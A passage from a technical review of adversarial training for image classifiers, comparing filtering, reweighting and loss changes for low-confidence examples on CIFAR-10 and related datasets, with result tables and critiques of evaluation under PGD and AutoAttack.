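| TRADES | 8/255 | 81.73% | 78.16% | 48.18% | 49.35% |
| TRADES | 12/255 | 76.56% | 73.53% | 45.40% | 46.85% |

With PGD training at the usual radius, removing low-confidence examples raised robust accuracy by 0.12 points, or 12 of the 10,000 test images, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.66 points. With TRADES, robust accuracy rose by 1.17 points and clean accuracy fell by 3.57. Even the TRADES gain is uncertain, because Dong and colleagues report 48.58% elsewhere in the same paper for what appears to be the same baseline, which would reduce the gain to 0.77 points.

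Removing low-confidence examples improved both clean and robust accuracy only for PGD training at 12/255. This fits the idea that a larger radius makes more of the images useless or harmful. But the resulting network is six points less accurate on clean images and only 1.1 points more robust than the one trained on all images at 8/255.

TRADES users can already exchange clean accuracy for robustness more simply by increasing the weight β. Dong and colleagues kept β at 6 throughout, so their results don't show whether removing images gives a better tradeoff than changing β.

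The effect of filtering also depends on the size of the network. When Dong and colleagues trained wide residual networks at 12/255, removing 20% of the images helped less as the networks got deeper, and it lowered the robust accuracy of a WRN-34-10. A large network can apparently make some use of images that a small one can only memorise, so it's doubtful that filtering would help the much larger networks at the top of RobustBench.

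### Pruning 10,000 images

Lee and colleagues found a larger gain when they removed the same share of CIFAR-10 from a WRN-28-10's training data. They measured robust accuracy with adaptive auto attack (A³), which serves the same purpose as AutoAttack but takes less computing time.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
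| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy by 1.56 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.49 points. Removing the easiest images lowered robust accuracy by 2.09 points and hardly changed clean accuracy. Easy images are largely redundant in ordinary training, but adversarial training seems to depend on them.

A gain of 1.56 points for a WRN-28-10 seems to conflict with the finding of Dong and colleagues that larger networks benefit less. The timing of the removal may explain part of the difference. In their experiments with different fractions of the data, Lee and colleagues trained on all images for the first 90 of 110 epochs and then pruned, ten epochs before the learning rate was first reduced. The network could therefore learn from the hard images, which were removed just before it would have started to memorise them. Dong and colleagues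 left the images out from the beginning. Nobody has compared the two schedules with the same network and the same ranking, though the experiment would be easy to run.

The figure of 1.56 points is probably also somewhat flattering. Lee and colleagues tried removing up to 35% of the images, and robust accuracy peaked at about 20%, the share in the table. A share that happens to do best on the test set will tend to do slightly worse on new images. Their results for a fixed share of 10% on four datasets are a better guide to what a user could expect. (STL-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes with only 5,000 labelled training images.)

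| Dataset | Training method | Clean, all → pruned | Robust, all → pruned | Robust gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 87.19% → 86.44% | 51.80% → 52.56% | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 85.66% → 84.07% | 54.08% → 54.64% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 62.88% → 62.28% | 27.36% → 28.05% | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 60.78% → 60.61% | 28.05% → 29.01% | 0.96 |
| SVHN | PGD | 92.96% → 92.68% | 35.20% → 40.87% | 5.67 |
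| SVHN | TRADES | 91.84% → 91.54% | 47.46% → 47.79% | 0.33 |
| STL-10 | PGD | 66.95% → 66.75% | 33.12% → 33.15% | 0.03 |
| STL-10 | TRADES | 66.40% → 65.39% | 33.16% → 34.91% | 1.75 |

The median gain in robust accuracy is about 0.7 points, and the median loss of clean accuracy is about 0.45. The large gain on SVHN was over an unusually weak unpruned network, which scored 52.88% under PGD but only 35.20% under A³, so something had gone wrong with its training that pruning partly repaired. TRADES on the same dataset started from 47.46% and gained a third of a point.

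The benefit disappears as the radius shrinks. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, pruning 10% of the images raised robust accuracy by 0.68 points with PGD training but lowered it by 0.18 points with TRADES. At 2/255, it lowered robust accuracy with both methods, by 0.34 and 0.60 points respectively. This agrees with Lee and Chung's finding that hardly any images are unlearnable at 2/255, which means that the network could have learned from almost all of the 5,000 images pruned at that radius.

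Results from training on hard images alone support the same conclusion. The 10,000 hardest images were useless for adversarial training at 8/255, but they gave 22.54% robust accuracy when Lee and colleagues trained and attacked a network at 2/255. Whether an image is worth keeping therefore depends on how strongly the training attack perturbs it.

### Why removal costs clean accuracy

Lee and colleagues use a simple model to show how the same training images can improve clean accuracy and damage robust accuracy. The model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A normal image contains a strong feature with an average value of ηy, where η is larger than the perturbation radius ε, so an attack cannot reverse it. A hard image instead has a detail that looks just as strong in the training set but averages only βηy on new images, where βη is less than ε. This detail still helps slightly to classify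 clean test images, but an attacker can easily reverse it.

Adversarial training on m normal and n hard images weights the two features in the ratio m to n, so the classifier relies more on the memorised detail as the number of hard images grows. Lee and colleagues use this to prove that hard images lower robust accuracy on both normal and hard test images.

For normal images, the proof works only if the classifier has a constant bias towards one class. Without the bias, the weight on the strong feature cancels out of their formula, and hard images make no difference. That is a serious gap, because two equally common, symmetrical classes give the classifier no reason to be biased. The gap arises because the formula doesn't let the attacker use the memorised detail on normal images, where it is absent but could be added. If the attacker may add it, the conclusion holds without any bias. Robust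 accuracy on normal images becomes

Φ(η − ε − (n/m) ε)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It falls as the share of hard images grows.

This example uses η = 2, ε = 1 and β = 0.4, with 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard training images and the same proportions in the test set. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the changes doesn't depend on them.

| Training images | Clean, normal | Clean, hard | Clean, overall | Robust, overall |
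|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and hard | 97.7% | 78.8% | 93.9% | 61.9% |
| Normal only | 97.7% | 50.0% | 88.2% | 67.3% |

Without hard training images, the classifier does no better than chance on hard test images, which lowers overall clean accuracy by almost six points. But an attacker also has one fewer feature to exploit on normal images, so overall robust accuracy rises by more than five points. Robust accuracy on hard test images is practically zero with or without the hard training images.

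All labels in this model are correct before and after the attack, so a gain in robust accuracy from filtering isn't evidence that the removed labels were wrong.

Dong and colleagues offer some evidence that wrong or doubtful labels play a part. They perturbed images from the hard and easy ends of their ranking with 20 steps of PGD at 16/255, twice the usual radius. In their judgment, the hard images took on striking features of the class that the network predicted, while the easy ones still clearly showed the original class.

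A follow-up experiment continued training an already robust network for 30 epochs, using an attack that pushed nearly every image towards "airplane". Robust accuracy on airplanes then fell well below that of a network trained with attacks towards other classes. Leaving out the hard images nearly eliminated this gap. The proposed explanation is that an attack can add real airplane features to an ambiguous picture of, say, a ship. Because the network is still trained to answer "ship", it would unlearn what airplanes look like.

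This is close to the label-change argument, but Dong and colleagues also inspected the lowest-ranked images and concluded that they were not simply mislabelled. The experiment could also work without wrong labels, because an image of a ship with no feature the network can rely on may cause the same damage even if a person would still recognise the ship.

They also found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training closed as they removed more hard images, and the two were about equal when only the easiest 10% remained. This makes the loss in clean accuracy look smaller than it is, because both networks were trained on just 5,000 easy CIFAR-10 images, and ordinary training had lost the hard images from which it benefits most. The result also seems to depend on the set-up. Lee and colleagues found that ordinary training on the 10,000 easiest images still gave clean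 accuracy about 17 points higher than adversarial training, though their easiest images were very unevenly spread over the classes, which may have hurt adversarial training more.

### Early stopping, stronger attacks and repeated runs

Filtering appears to help most when training runs without early stopping. Dong and colleagues found that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 disappeared once they filtered out about 30% of the images for PGD training or 50% for TRADES. When they removed images at random, it persisted at nearly every training set size. Less data normally makes overfitting worse, so robust overfitting is unusual in that filtering can eliminate it.

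Early stopping gives most of the same benefit without removing any examples. Lee and colleagues left out the 5,000 hardest images from the start and measured robust accuracy at the end of training. It rose from 46.07% to 48.81% with PGD training, a gain of 2.74 points, and by 2.09 points with TRADES. When they compared networks at the best checkpoint, removing the same number of images gained only 0.76 points with PGD training and 0.56 with TRADES. Roughly three quarters of the improvement at the end of training therefore came from avoiding overfitting that early stopping would also have avoided.

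Training on the full set with early stopping also reached 51.80% robust accuracy, three points higher than training on the pruned set without early stopping. The training schedules may have differed between these experiments, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain, but there is little doubt about the ranking. Pruning 10% of the images is not enough to replace early stopping. Dong and colleagues likewise found that overfitting vanished only when around 30% were pruned.

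The measured effect of filtering is more favorable under stronger attacks, even though such attacks usually shrink the gains that papers report. In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, pruning lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.26 points for PGD training and 0.42 for TRADES, but raised it under the stronger A³. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment five times with 20% of the images removed. Under PGD, the networks trained on all images were about two points more accurate, even when the attack had 1,000 steps. Under Square Attack and RayS, which use no gradients, the difference was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Under AutoAttack, the networks trained on the filtered images were possibly more accurate.

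The likely reason is that hard images make PGD less effective without making the network correspondingly more robust. Dong and colleagues added 500 hard images to a set of 10,000 easy ones and compared accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack. The gap widened substantially when the hard images came from "airplane" and "ship", whose images look similar, but not when they came from "airplane" and "horse". If similar features occur under two different labels, the gradient becomes a less reliable guide to the direction PGD should take. Anyone who tested filtering with PGD alone would therefore conclude that filtering does harm.

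The gain isn't an artefact of a weak attack, but it is less clear whether it exceeds the random variation between training runs. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point, and different starting weights add more variation. Comparing two networks on the same images reduces the sampling error. The five runs by Dong and colleagues do not establish a gain for PGD training, and Lee and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs.

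The consistency of the results is evidence for a real effect. All eight comparisons at 8/255 in the table from Lee and colleagues favour pruning. If pruning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance only once in 256 cases. The four comparisons by Dong and colleagues, which use a different ranking and a smaller network, also favour pruning. Pruning therefore probably gives a small average gain at this radius, although any single figure in these tables could be off by as much as the gain itself.

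### How many images to remove

The right number depends on what the filter is supposed to achieve. The table combines results from both groups for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Aim | Network and training method | Share of images to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Highest robust accuracy | WRN-28-10, PGD | About 20% |
| No robust overfitting | PreActResNet-18, PGD | About 30% |
| Smallest training set that costs less than one point | PreActResNet-18, PGD | 40% |
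| No robust overfitting | PreActResNet-18, TRADES | About 50% |

Trying several pruning thresholds is feasible for any one dataset, although Lee and colleagues consider it intractable to find the best one because it changes with the dataset and the radius. They needed 47 hours on a single graphics processor for 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. If pruning starts at epoch 90 of 110, each additional threshold requires only the last 20 epochs, or less than five hours. A researcher could therefore try several thresholds in a few days and choose among them with held-out training images, as Rice and colleagues did for early stopping. But if the gain is less than a point, a thousand held-out images would be far too few to identify the best threshold reliably.

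Their more fundamental objection is that there may be no natural boundary. Images range continuously from easy to hard, and many in the middle contain both features that survive an attack and details that the network can only memorise. Any cut-off will therefore discard some useful images and keep some harmful ones.

Lee and colleagues avoided the cut-off by reducing each image's weight in the loss in proportion to its difficulty, so that only the hardest images had little weight. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 53.2% with PGD training and 54.88% with TRADES, slightly higher than with 10% pruning. Clean accuracy still fell by about one percentage point. Smoothing the labels in proportion to difficulty gave higher robust and clean accuracy than reducing the weights.

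For simpler classifiers, such as those that assign an image to the class of its nearest neighbours, Xiong and colleagues describe a method that removes the fewest training examples needed to keep examples with different labels apart under the largest permitted perturbation. On CIFAR-10, this method would remove nothing at 8/255, because training images with different labels are already far enough apart.

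Xiong and colleagues also doubt that such selection can help more complex classifiers, because it changes the training set but not the images the classifier will later have to classify. The same objection applies to filtering by difficulty, since a network that has never trained on blurred or unusual pictures will still have to classify them in use. Lee and colleagues' pruned network, for example, classified none of the 5,000 removed images correctly under attack, though a network trained on all images would probably do little better on new pictures of this kind.

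### Hard classes and average accuracy

A filter that ranks all images together removes far more from some classes than from others. In CIFAR-10, the hardest images are mostly of animals. With PGD training on all images, Lee and colleagues measured 67.62% robust accuracy across airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships and trucks, and 35.98% across birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs.

To see whether this imbalance matters, they pruned 10% of CIFAR-10 either by removing the hardest images overall or by removing the same number from each class. They measured difficulty in four ways. Two were how often the network misclassified the image during training and the image's average cross-entropy loss. The other two were the EL2N score, which is the distance between the network's probabilities and the one-hot label, and the C-score, which estimates how often a network classifies the image correctly without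 having trained on it. The table shows robust accuracy with TRADES, which was 54.08% without pruning.

| Measure of difficulty | Hardest 10% overall | Hardest 10% of each class |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of misclassification | 54.64% | 54.22% |
| Average cross-entropy loss | 54.45% | 54.01% |
| EL2N score | 54.28% | 54.07% |
| C-score | 54.25% | 53.97% |

When filtering removed the same number of images from every class, the gain in robust accuracy nearly disappeared, ranging from −0.11 to 0.14 points. Clean accuracy still fell, by 1.85 points for the first measure.

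The second row, a filter on average loss, is the closest of these experiments to filtering by confidence, because cross-entropy loss depends only on the confidence in the assigned label. The filter gained 0.37 points when it ranked all images together and lost 0.07 points when it treated the classes equally.

This casts doubt on the idea that removal works by getting rid of bad examples. If that were the whole explanation, removing the worst examples of each class should also help. Balanced pruning may remove the wrong images, since the hardest 10% of the automobiles may be usable while many more than 10% of the cats are not. Another explanation is that a network trained on fewer cats will predict "cat" less often. It will then misclassify more cats and fewer dogs, and the average over all classes may rise even though the network has not become better at recognising anything.

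Measuring robust accuracy for each class would show which explanation is right. Lee and colleagues published these figures for their smoothing method, which improved both groups of classes, but not for pruning. Until someone publishes them for pruning, it would be unwise to assume that all classes share the gain from an unbalanced filter. For most uses, a half-point gain in average robust accuracy would not justify lower robust accuracy on cats and birds.

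Class imbalance cannot explain all the effects of hard images. Dong and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into an easy half and a hard half, each with the same number of images per class. Adversarial training on the easy half gave high robust accuracy and almost no overfitting, while the hard half gave much lower accuracy and strong overfitting. Easy images are clearly more useful for adversarial training, but this doesn't mean that removing the hard images from the full training set would help much.

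### Selecting extra and generated images

Filtering by confidence makes more sense for images that researchers add to a dataset than for the original images. People labelled the original CIFAR-10 images, nearly all of them correctly, so low confidence on those images is better evidence about the network than about the label. An added image may have no human label. Typically a classifier assigns one, and its confidence is then direct evidence of whether the label is right. Low confidence may also mean that the image belongs to none of the classes, or that an image generator has produced something unrecognisable.

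Removing generated images also does less harm than removing original ones, because researchers can generate replacements, while the supply of original images is fixed.

Dong and colleagues mention that Gowal and colleagues (2020) used confidence to select additional images that resemble the original dataset. Dong and colleagues also cite findings that unrelated extra images can make a network less robust, and recommend choosing extra data carefully. But they did not test selecting extra images by confidence, so their removal experiments support it only indirectly.

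Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and a million generated images and reached 57.26% robust accuracy. When they softened the labels of the generated images in proportion to their difficulty, robust accuracy rose to 57.62% and clean accuracy from 84.82% to 85.2%. Softening only the labels of the original images gave 57.35% robust accuracy. Hard generated images therefore seem to do a little harm, and reducing that harm did not lower clean accuracy in this case. The differences are again small enough to be due to chance, and the experiment changed labels instead of discarding images.

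Selecting images by confidence favours those most like the images the classifier already handles well, so a strict threshold will fill the training set with typical airplanes and ships and add few unusual cats. Choosing the images labelled most confidently within each class keeps the classes balanced but still favours typical members of each class. To test whether the filter helps, researchers would need to train one network on the generated images labelled most confidently and another on the same number chosen at random, with the same class proportions, and report clean and robust accuracy for each class.

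## Why do some methods give low-confidence examples more weight?

Several methods give low-confidence examples more weight because an attack can most easily push these images across the decision boundary, where the network's prediction changes. On this view, training on images that no attack can get misclassified wastes effort. The best-known of these methods raised accuracy under the PGD attack by about six points, but under stronger attacks most did no better than plain adversarial training, and several did worse.

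*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which introduced the GAIRAT method, argues for this weighting on the grounds that model capacity is limited. A ResNet-18 can fit every clean CIFAR-10 training image, but after 100 epochs of adversarial training it still misclassifies many of the perturbed ones. The paper proposes using the capacity for "attackable" images near the decision boundary rather than "guarded" ones far from it. When the learning rate first drops, the number of guarded images jumps, and the paper attributes the robust overfitting that follows to their dominance in later updates.

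An experiment that motivated MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training, also from 2020) supports the same conclusion. According to the survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a network trained with ten-step PGD misclassified 13% of its training images. Leaving these images unperturbed in adversarial training drastically reduced robustness, while leaving the same number of correctly classified images unperturbed had little effect. This is consistent with the finding that removing hard images helps slightly, because an unperturbed hard image stays in the training set, and the network can fit it with features that an attacker can easily reverse.

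### The weighting rules

MART adds a weighted penalty to the loss on the attacked image x′:

loss = BCE(x′, y) + λ · (1 − p(y | x)) · KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x′) )

BCE is the usual cross-entropy plus a term, −log(1 − max p(k | x′)), that penalises the most probable wrong class k. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the attack changes the network's output probabilities. The factor 1 − p(y | x) gives the KL term the most weight where confidence on the clean image is lowest. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) sets λ to 6, as the original MART paper does.

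GAIRAT weights the adversarial loss itself by the number of PGD steps, κ, for which the network still classifies the image correctly, out of a maximum of K:

w = ½ [ 1 + tanh( λ + 5 (1 − 2κ/K) ) ]

The algorithm divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch. In the main experiments, λ (which here shifts the weighting curve) is 0, and the weighting starts only after 60 epochs of ordinary adversarial training, because the decision boundary is not very meaningful before then.

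With ten steps, κ has only eleven possible values, and it depends on the path the attack takes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, show an image that ordinary PGD failed to flip in 50 steps and an improved version flipped after about 15. Their own method, MAIL, replaces the step count with a margin, the probability of the assigned label minus that of the most probable other class:

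w = sigmoid( −γ (margin − β) )

β sets the margin at which the weight begins to fall, and γ sets how steeply it falls. The margin can be computed on either the clean or the attacked image.

### One batch of three images

The following batch contains three images: a clear ship, a cat near the decision boundary, and a deer that an annotator labelled "horse". The probabilities are invented.

| | Ship | Cat | Deer labelled "horse" |
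|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, clean image | 95% | 60% | 10% |
| Confidence, attacked image | 80% | 35% | 3% |
| Most probable other class, attacked image | 10% | 45% | 85% |
| PGD steps survived, out of 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

The next table shows each image's share of the total weight. MAIL uses the margin of the attacked image with γ = 10 and β = 0, and the filter discards images with less than 20% confidence.

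| Rule | Ship | Cat | Deer labelled "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| MART (weighted penalty only) | 3.7% | 29.6% | 66.7% |
| GAIRAT | under 0.01% | 46.8% | 53.2% |
| MAIL | 0.05% | 42.2% | 57.7% |
| Confidence filter | 50% | 50% | 0% |

MART, GAIRAT and MAIL all give the most weight to the mislabelled deer, the one image that the filter discards.

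These weights multiply influences that are already unequal. Under cross-entropy, an example pushes up the score of its assigned class with a strength of one minus its confidence, which is 0.20 for the ship, 0.65 for the cat and 0.97 for the deer. The deer therefore accounts for 53% of the total push in plain training, and 63% with GAIRAT. In this batch, GAIRAT mainly reduces the influence of the ship, the easy image, whose share falls from 11% to almost nothing. The share of the cat, which is near the boundary, only rises from 36% to 37%.

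*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT) notes that misclassified images far from the boundary may be outliers and could be discarded, but it does not address outliers and gives all misclassified images large weights. In *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training*, Hu, Yang and colleagues object that such methods assume a clean dataset and perform worse if it contains outliers. GAIRAT also gives more weight to images whose predicted label PGD changes in very few steps, and Zhu and colleagues found that these images are likely to be mislabelled.

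Ambiguous images also get large weights when a network learns the weights instead of a fixed rule setting them. In *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022), an auxiliary network gave high weights mostly to birds, cats and other animals. Many of these images were hard for people to identify even without a perturbation. *A3T* (2022) treats such images the opposite way. It attributes misclassification to very close images of another class, and reduces the influence of misclassified examples on the decision boundary.

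### Accuracy under PGD and under stronger attacks

With a WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT reached 57.81% accuracy under twenty steps of PGD at its best checkpoint, compared with 51.96% for plain adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell by 1.17 points, to 85.75%. These figures are medians of five runs, so random variation does not explain the gain. However, the gain may not extend to other attacks. In the paper's appendix, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with either method fell to around 40% under the C&W attack, which targets the difference between class scores instead of the cross-entropy.

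Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found that a very small change to PGD removed the gain. They multiplied the network's class scores by ten while computing the attack. This does not change which class has the highest score, so the original network also misclassifies every image that fools the scaled one. The table gives accuracy at the end of training. The longer attack runs 40 steps from each of five random starts.

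| Training method | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 20 steps, scores × 10 | PGD, 5 × 40 steps | PGD, 5 × 40 steps, scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Scaling makes the attack weaker against plain adversarial training and much stronger against GAIRAT. Under the strongest attack on each network, plain training scores 46.08% and GAIRAT 43.27%, so GAIRAT goes from seven points ahead under ordinary PGD to almost three behind. The comparison is slightly rough because Hitaj and colleagues took the unscaled figures from the GAIRAT paper but ran the scaled attacks on a public plain model and a GAIRAT network they had retrained.

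In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) ran AutoAttack's component attacks on a PreActResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Almost all the methods that favour images near the decision boundary beat plain adversarial training under PGD, but their accuracy against the worst attack was lower.

Published AutoAttack figures for a WRN-28-10 trained with 500,000 extra images are consistent with this. The baseline in the table uses both the extra images and the TRADES loss.

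| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Baseline with GAIRAT weights | 89.36% | 59.64% |
| MART | 87.50% | 56.29% |

The GAIRAT version gained 0.11 points, or 11 test images. Even that small gain may not come from the weights, because this version also trained on C&W examples.

### Why the PGD gains shrank

Kanai and colleagues trace the weakness to the logit margin, which is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. After plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the margins of the attacked training images form two groups, one near zero and one well above it. After training with the weighted methods, they form a single group near zero. The weighted methods let the easy images move towards the decision boundary without moving the difficult ones away from it, as one would expect if easy images get very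 little weight.

Small margins also make PGD less effective. The cross-entropy gradient raises the score of each wrong class in proportion to its probability. Suppose the correct class has a score of 1.0, its closest rival 0.8 and the other eight classes 0. The rival then has a probability of 17% and the other eight share 62%, so only 22% of the total increase goes to the rival, the only class that could realistically win. If all scores are multiplied by ten, the rival's share rises to more than 99%. Hitaj and colleagues describe PGD's weakness on the unscaled scores as gradient masking. AutoAttack includes a loss that is based on differences between scores and does not depend on their scale.

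Kanai and colleagues also show why a larger weight does little for a difficult image. In a simplified model where training moves the scores directly, the margin under weighted cross-entropy eventually grows like log(Kwt), where K is the number of classes, w the weight and t the training time. Doubling an image's weight therefore adds only log 2, or about 0.7, to its margin. Their alternative keeps cross-entropy for easy images but switches to a different loss for images with small margins:

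ℓ = −z_y + Σₖ log(1 + exp(zₖ))

Here zₖ is the score of class k and z_y is the score of the assigned label. In the same model, this loss eventually produces margins twice as large as those from cross-entropy, whatever the weights. Kanai and colleagues report higher accuracy under AutoAttack than with plain adversarial training, MART, GAIRAT or MAIL. Focusing on boundary images can therefore improve robustness, provided that it does not worsen results on the easy ones.

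### Do high-confidence examples cause robust overfitting?

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, also attribute robust overfitting to examples that the network already fits well. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and left out adversarial examples within certain loss ranges. Robust overfitting disappeared when they left out small-loss examples, which are those with high confidence in the assigned label, but continued when they left out large-loss examples. They left out small-loss examples from the beginning of training, but large-loss examples only from about epoch 100, to keep training stable.

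Yu and colleagues did not want to lose training data, so their method, minimum loss constrained adversarial training, keeps the small-loss examples and raises their loss. On CIFAR-10 it acts on every example with a loss below 1.5. One version multiplies the loss by the factor that raises it to 1.5. In the batch above, the ship's loss of 0.22 is multiplied by 6.7, the cat's loss is multiplied by 1.4, and the deer's loss of 3.5 is unchanged. This is nearly the reverse of GAIRAT's weighting. Yu and colleagues argue that such large updates keep the network from fitting the training data closely.

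The other version shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on small-loss examples, then computes the update at the shifted weights. The table shows the results for PreActResNet-18.

| Training method | Clean, best | PGD-20, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.11% | 52.29% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| Minimum loss, scaling | 78.73% | 56.90% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
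| Minimum loss, weight perturbation | 84.10% | 58.48% | 50.70% | 50.32% |

Yu and colleagues used loss scaling to test their explanation of overfitting, and expected it to be vulnerable to scaled scores. It gained 4.6 points under PGD but lost almost 20 under AutoAttack.

Perturbing the weights against small-loss examples raised AutoAttack accuracy by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and from 23.61% to 25.66% on CIFAR-100. It also improved clean accuracy and left almost no overfitting. But most of the CIFAR-10 gain does not depend on selecting small-loss examples, because an earlier method that perturbs the weights against all examples reached 49.94%, only 0.76 points lower.

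### Small loss and hard images

The finding can be consistent with the evidence that networks overfit by memorising hard images, because loss and difficulty are measured over different periods. Loss describes an example at one moment, while the measures of difficulty used by Lee and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues describe an image over a whole training run. An image that the network misclassifies for 100 epochs and then memorises is hard by their measures but ends up with a small loss.

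Yu and colleagues' own results support this reading. They compared examples whose loss was already small before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 with those whose loss became small afterwards, and found that the second group caused most of the overfitting. Lee and colleagues saw robust accuracy on hard training images begin to rise at the same point. Leaving out an example once its loss is small would then work like early stopping for a single image, because the network stops training on it before memorising it completely.

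The minimum-loss method's threshold of 1.5 corresponds to a confidence of only 22%, so the method also acts on many examples that are not easy, including the cat in the batch, which the network misclassifies under attack. The CIFAR-100 threshold of 4.0 corresponds to a confidence of 1.8%, barely above the 1% expected from guessing. In practice the method limits confidence on most of the training set. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) measured this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In plain adversarial training, average confidence in the assigned label rose to at least 50% after the learning rate dropped, and the share of examples with a loss below 0.5 grew to more than 40%. With the weight-perturbation version, average confidence was still about 40% at epoch 200, and only 20% of the examples had a loss below 0.5.

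The result for large-loss examples is harder to reconcile with the idea that memorising hard images causes overfitting. If that idea is right, leaving out the examples with the largest loss at epoch 100 should reduce overfitting, and Dong and colleagues did eliminate it by removing about 30% of the images. Yu and colleagues may have left in too many moderately hard images, which the network could still memorise later. Loss in a single epoch is also a less reliable measure of difficulty than an image's whole training history. A direct test would be to count how many of the 5,217 images that Lee and Chung found unlearnable reach a small loss after epoch 100.

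### Examples for accuracy and examples for robustness

Ge, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* that low-confidence and high-confidence images serve different purposes, so a single weight per image is too crude. They ranked CIFAR-10 training images by a running average of the network's confidence under attack, and called the lowest 30% accuracy-crucial and the highest 30% robustness-crucial.

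They then trained a PreActResNet-18 with TRADES. After the first drop in the learning rate at epoch 50, they changed the weight of either the accuracy term or the robustness term in the TRADES loss for one of the two groups.

- **Accuracy term, low-confidence images.** Raising its weight from 1 to 1.5 clearly improved clean accuracy but caused severe robust overfitting. Lowering it to 0.5 reduced overfitting and cost a lot of clean accuracy.
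- **Accuracy term, high-confidence images.** Changing its weight made little difference, probably because the network had learned these images early on.
- **Robustness term, low-confidence images.** Lowering its weight from 6 to 4 gained clean accuracy at a smaller cost in robustness than lowering it for high-confidence images.
- **Robustness term, high-confidence images.** Raising its weight from 6 to 18 gained robustness at a smaller cost in clean accuracy than raising it for low-confidence images.

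Whereas filtering removes low-confidence images, MART and GAIRAT both put more emphasis on making them robust. According to Ge and colleagues, both methods have worse robust overfitting than TRADES. The GAIRAT paper reports less overfitting, but its comparison is with plain adversarial training.

Ge and colleagues propose weighting the robustness term by an image's rank, so that the clearest images get the most weight. This improved the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy for TRADES on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but they measured it with PGD-20, the kind of test that had overstated GAIRAT's robustness. Their AutoAttack results are for single-step training, where they varied the attack step size by rank instead of a loss weight. The table shows how this affected GradAlign, a method designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

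| Dataset | Clean accuracy, before → after | AutoAttack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.96% → 76.50% | 38.41% → 40.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.65% → 49.78% | 17.03% → 17.38% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 35.54% → 53.36% | 11.28% → 12.61% |

Both kinds of accuracy rose on all three datasets, which seldom happened when hard images were removed. However, the baselines are weak, and the original method used the same step size for every image. Part of the improvement, especially the 18-point gain in clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, may come from a better average step size rather than from the ranking. A control with a tuned, uniform step size would separate the two effects.

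### Entropy weighting in recent work

Researchers still give uncertain examples more weight in adversarial distillation, where a small "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a robust "teacher". *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) weights each example by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on an image perturbed to fool the student. Examples on which the teacher is very confident get less weight because perturbations made against the student often fail to transfer to the teacher on those examples. Entropy predicts transfer moderately well. On CIFAR-10, it correctly ranked a random pair of one transferable and one non-transferable example about 77% of the time. Weighting by entropy on the attacked image also produced a more robust student than weighting by entropy on the clean image.

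In the batch above, this rule would give the cat more weight if the teacher split its probability between two animals, but not the deer if the teacher confidently classified it as a deer. MART, GAIRAT and MAIL do not distinguish between these cases, because they measure how poorly the prediction fits the assigned label. A confident prediction that contradicts a wrong label therefore gets the largest weight.

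## Is it better to perturb uncertain images less than to remove them?

Perturbing uncertain images less is better than removing them if the aim is clean accuracy, but it usually doesn't improve robust accuracy much at 8/255. In the more reliable comparisons on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rises by two to four points, while robust accuracy stays level or falls by about a point. Two papers report far larger gains in robust accuracy, but there are good reasons to doubt both results.

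The idea of perturbing uncertain images less comes from the link between label noise and the perturbation radius. If an ambiguous image harms training mainly because the attack moves it too far, a smaller perturbation should leave its label about as accurate as it was for the clean image. Unlike removal, this keeps the image in the training set, so the network can still learn from it.

### Stopping the attack early

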